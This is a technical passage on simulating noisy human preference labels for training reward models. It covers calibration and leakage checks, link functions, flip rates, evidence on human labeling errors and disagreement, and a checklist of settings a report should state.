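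Order can leak in other ways, for example through response identifiers or the sequence of rows in the file. A small classifier trained on everything in the training file except the text can test for this, and it should score 50% on new pairs. In a related test, the difference $c-p$ between each label and its probability should average zero in any group of pairs chosen without looking at the labels. For example, the share of labels favouring the longer response should match the average probability for the longer response to within 0.8 percentage points. A larger difference means the labels contain a length bias that the link does not include.

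The final check is a logistic regression that predicts the label from the gold gap. The fitted slope should lie between about 1.59 and 1.73, and the intercept should be within 0.05 of zero. An intercept outside that range is another sign of position bias. If the simulation includes flips, the regression also needs a flip rate, because an ordinary logistic regression would underestimate the slope.

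### Checks on the trained model

Training a second model on soft labels, with the same pairs and starting weights, helps show why a model trained on sampled labels fails to recover the gold reward. If the second model also fails, the cause is the network, the choice of pairs or the optimiser. If it succeeds, the cause is the random draws used to sample the labels.

The stored probabilities also set a floor for the loss. A perfect model's average loss is the average of $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is 0.51 for the six pairs of the running example at $k=1$. A training loss below the floor means the model is memorising individual draws. A loss clearly below it on new pairs suggests a leak between the training and test sets.

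Accuracy on noisy test labels has a ceiling. A perfect model disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 75% when 25% of the test labels are wrong. A model that scores 74% on those labels may therefore be nearly perfect.

Noisy test labels also weight mistakes unequally. If the better response wins with probability $p$, ranking the pair wrongly lowers the expected score on it from $p$ to $1-p$, a loss of $2p-1$, which is small for close pairs. In the running example at $k=1$, the results are:

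| Model | Accuracy on clean labels | Expected accuracy on sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks all six pairs correctly | 100% | 76% |
| Ranks only BC wrongly | 83% | 74% |
| Ranks only AD wrongly | 83% | 62% |

Accuracy on clean labels counts all mistakes equally, although confusing the best response with the worst is far more serious than confusing two with similar rewards. An experimenter should therefore also report the average gold reward of the responses that the model selects or writes. If the results will be compared with results on human data, which has no clean labels, the experimenter should add accuracy on noisy labels.

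### When the generator and the learner share a model

Labels that pass all these checks can still make a training method look better than it would with human labels. If one Bradley-Terry model generates the labels and another learns from them, the learner's assumptions are true by construction: a single reward exists, choices depend only on the reward gap, and errors follow the logistic curve. In Im and Li's theoretical analysis, the "true" reward behind the randomly drawn labels is also a linear function of the embeddings that the model's last layer uses, so the learner can represent that reward exactly.

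Such a simulation can still provide strong evidence against a method, because a method that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to do better when they don't. Sun and colleagues' finding that classifiers beat Bradley-Terry reward models on noisy Bradley-Terry labels is informative for this reason. Success is weaker evidence, because it shows that the method can recover a reward of the assumed kind but not that human preferences follow one.

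The easiest remedy is to generate the labels with a probit or Cauchy link, or with slopes that vary between annotators, and leave the learner unchanged. The experimenter should recalibrate each version to the same wrong-label rate. Otherwise, a change in the results may come from the number of errors instead of their distribution.

A more demanding test adds errors that depend on the content. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) compared artificial and human errors in text classification. Performance stayed high even at high levels of uniform random noise, but not with human errors, because these correlate with the text and a model can learn their pattern. Realistic noise was created by picking an annotator at random, using all of that annotator's labels that differed from the final ones, and repeating this until the target error rate was reached. The same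 method would work for preference pairs, using several reward models as the annotators, each with its own consistent faults.

Label errors do more damage when they fall on examples the learner already gets wrong. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of vision-language models that train on examples they generate themselves, records for each test question whether the label is wrong and whether the untrained model is wrong. Suppose a reward model starts out wrong on 300 of 1,000 pairs, and 250 of the labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 75 pairs have both, and the labels are right on 75% of the pairs where the model needs correcting. If 200 pairs have both, the labels are right on only a third of those pairs, so training reinforces the model's mistakes even though the overall label error rate is still 25%. With a link function, both kinds of error are more common on pairs with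 small reward gaps, so a check for overlap should compare pairs with similar gaps.

The gold model also has faults. *CHARM* (2025) compared a reward model's scores for 24 language models with win rates calculated from human votes, and found that the reward model overvalued some of them. In a simulation, this bias would become part of the ground truth, and a learner built from the same base model might share it. Repeating the experiment with a gold model from another developer tests whether the conclusion depends on one model's biases.

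### What human labels look like

Im and Li cite two papers that put the noise in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset above 25%. An overall rate does not show which pairs are mislabeled, so it cannot help in choosing between a link function and random flips.

Wang and colleagues state that annotators make more errors on slight preferences than on strong ones, since it is easy to see when one response is much better. They did not measure this, but they use it to argue for a loss that gives strong preferences more weight. Their data do fit the idea that close pairs are harder, since in 22% of the samples the annotators disagreed and their average preference rounded to zero.

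Wang and colleagues dropped these pairs, along with the 10% of tasks that had the widest disagreement. Many published human datasets have gone through a similar filter, and a simulation should imitate it. For example, if three independent annotators are each right 75% of the time on a pair, a unanimous label is right 96% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small direct measurement. Participants compared two answers to one of their own earlier chatbot queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

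| Strength of the original preference | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The difference is in the direction a link function predicts, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the disagreements may be ties instead of reversals. If they were all reversals, and all pairs in the same row had the same probability $p$ that a person picks the preferred response, the agreement rate would be $p^2+(1-p)^2$. The scaled gaps would then be about 0.9 for slight preferences and 1.7 for strong ones. At 1.7, a person picks the less preferred response 15% of the time.

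*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a larger test of the link's shape. Anthropic's researchers grouped pairs by the difference in their reward model's scores and plotted how often people agreed with the model against the logistic curve with a slope of 1. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Models trained on both helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with them more often than the scores implied, so the matching slope is a little above 1.

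This supports the logistic link as a description of average behaviour, but it is not independent evidence, because the scores came from a model trained with the logistic loss on the same kind of labels. That training tends to stretch or compress the gaps until they fit the curve. Calibration also doesn't show whether the probability for an individual pair is right, since a group with 75% agreement may mix pairs at 60% and 90%. The result covers only responses like those in the training data. One of the researchers' test questions asked how US presidential elections work, and the model scored a fluent answer with subtle errors much higher than an honest "I don't know". If that model supplied the gold reward, nearly every simulated label would favour the misleading answer.

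A slope of 1 is natural only if the gold model's scores are calibrated in this way. Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard benchmark. With a slope of 1, a pair with a gap of 10 on that scale would almost never get a wrong label.

In the angle-judging experiment, where the true gaps are known, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reports that the pooled choices follow a logistic curve with a slope of 1.14 per step of difference. This predicts about 3% errors at the largest gap, three steps. Looking at one option for a second longer than the other was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step of difference. The direction of causation is uncertain, because people may look longer at the option they are about to choose.

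Neither of these logistic curves includes a flip rate. To estimate one for text, an experimenter could collect 1,000 human labels on pairs with a scaled gap of 6. The logistic curve alone would produce 2 or 3 errors, so 30 errors would suggest a flip rate of nearly 3%.

Another approach is to choose the noise that makes trained models behave as they do with human data. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) is a simulator in which prompted language models act as annotators. Its developers wanted it to reproduce over-optimisation, where a policy gets worse as it is trained further against a reward model. Flipping labels contributed more to this effect than varying the annotators. Of the flip rates they tried (0, 17.5, 25 and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. That rate made the simulator realistic in this one respect, but it is not an estimate of how often people are wrong. Gao and colleagues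 saw the same kind of decline with hard labels, so flips are not always necessary.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

Suppose 60% of labels favour response A over response B. Everyone might choose A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people might always choose A and the rest always B. With one label per person, the labels look the same in both cases. A reward model learns a reward gap of 0.41 from either, as if everyone slightly preferred A. In the second case, a policy that maximises this reward gives 40% of people the response they like less, and more labels do not change that.

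Repeated labels can separate the cases. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ chooses A. Two labels from the same person agree at an average rate of $\mathbb{E}[p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2]$. Labels from two different people agree at a rate of $\bar p^2+(1-\bar p)^2$, where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_i$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{agreement within people} - \text{agreement between people} = 2\operatorname{Var}(p_i).$$

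In the first case, both rates are 52%, so the variance is zero. In the second, people always agree with themselves but agree with each other only 52% of the time. The formula requires the errors in a person's two labels to be independent, so each person should give the second label only after forgetting the first.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends collecting repeated ratings on clear cases, such as an answer that is obviously wrong or off topic. Attentive annotators should agree on these, so differences between the ratings come almost entirely from carelessness. For ratings on a scale, the study treats a difference as inconsistent if it is more than 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference on the clear cases. For preference pairs, it treats any reversal as inconsistent.

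A single reward may not fully explain how people vote between chatbots. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena. The best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. In 2,000 datasets simulated from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, sampling noise alone left 2.5% unexplained on average, and it left 4.2% or more in under 1% of the datasets. The misfit is small, and it was no longer clearly significant when ties counted as half a win for each side. The votes also combine many people and prompts, so the analysis cannot show whether disagreement, uneven attention or different prompts caused the misfit.

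A simulation with several gold rewards should record which simulated person gave each label. The results should then include the gold reward for each group, because an average can hide a poor fit for small groups. Imai and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO on human labels tended to fit the preferences of underrepresented education groups less well than the average.

### Settings to report

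Another researcher needs the following to reproduce a set of simulated labels:

- **Responses:** the prompts, the model that wrote the responses, its sampling settings, the number of responses per prompt, and any removal of duplicates.
- **Gold reward:** the exact version of the model, the format of its input, and any clipping or rescaling of its scores.
- **Pairs:** the rule for forming them, their number, any filters, and whether filtering came before or after setting the slope.
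- **Link:** its formula, the slope in raw units, and the slope multiplied by the root mean square gap.
- **Labels:** hard, sampled or soft, the number of draws per pair, and whether the draws stay fixed across epochs.
- **Added faults:** the flip rate, whether it fixes the number of flips or applies to each label independently, the treatment of ties, and the formula for any bias.
- **Annotators:** the number of simulated people, their slopes and gold rewards, and which pairs each one labelled.
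- **Error rates:** the expected and measured share of wrong labels, overall and by size of gap.
- **Test set:** how it was separated from the training prompts, and whether its labels are clean or noisy.
- **Random numbers:** the seed and the order of the pairs, or preferably a file with the gap, the probability and the random numbers for every pair.
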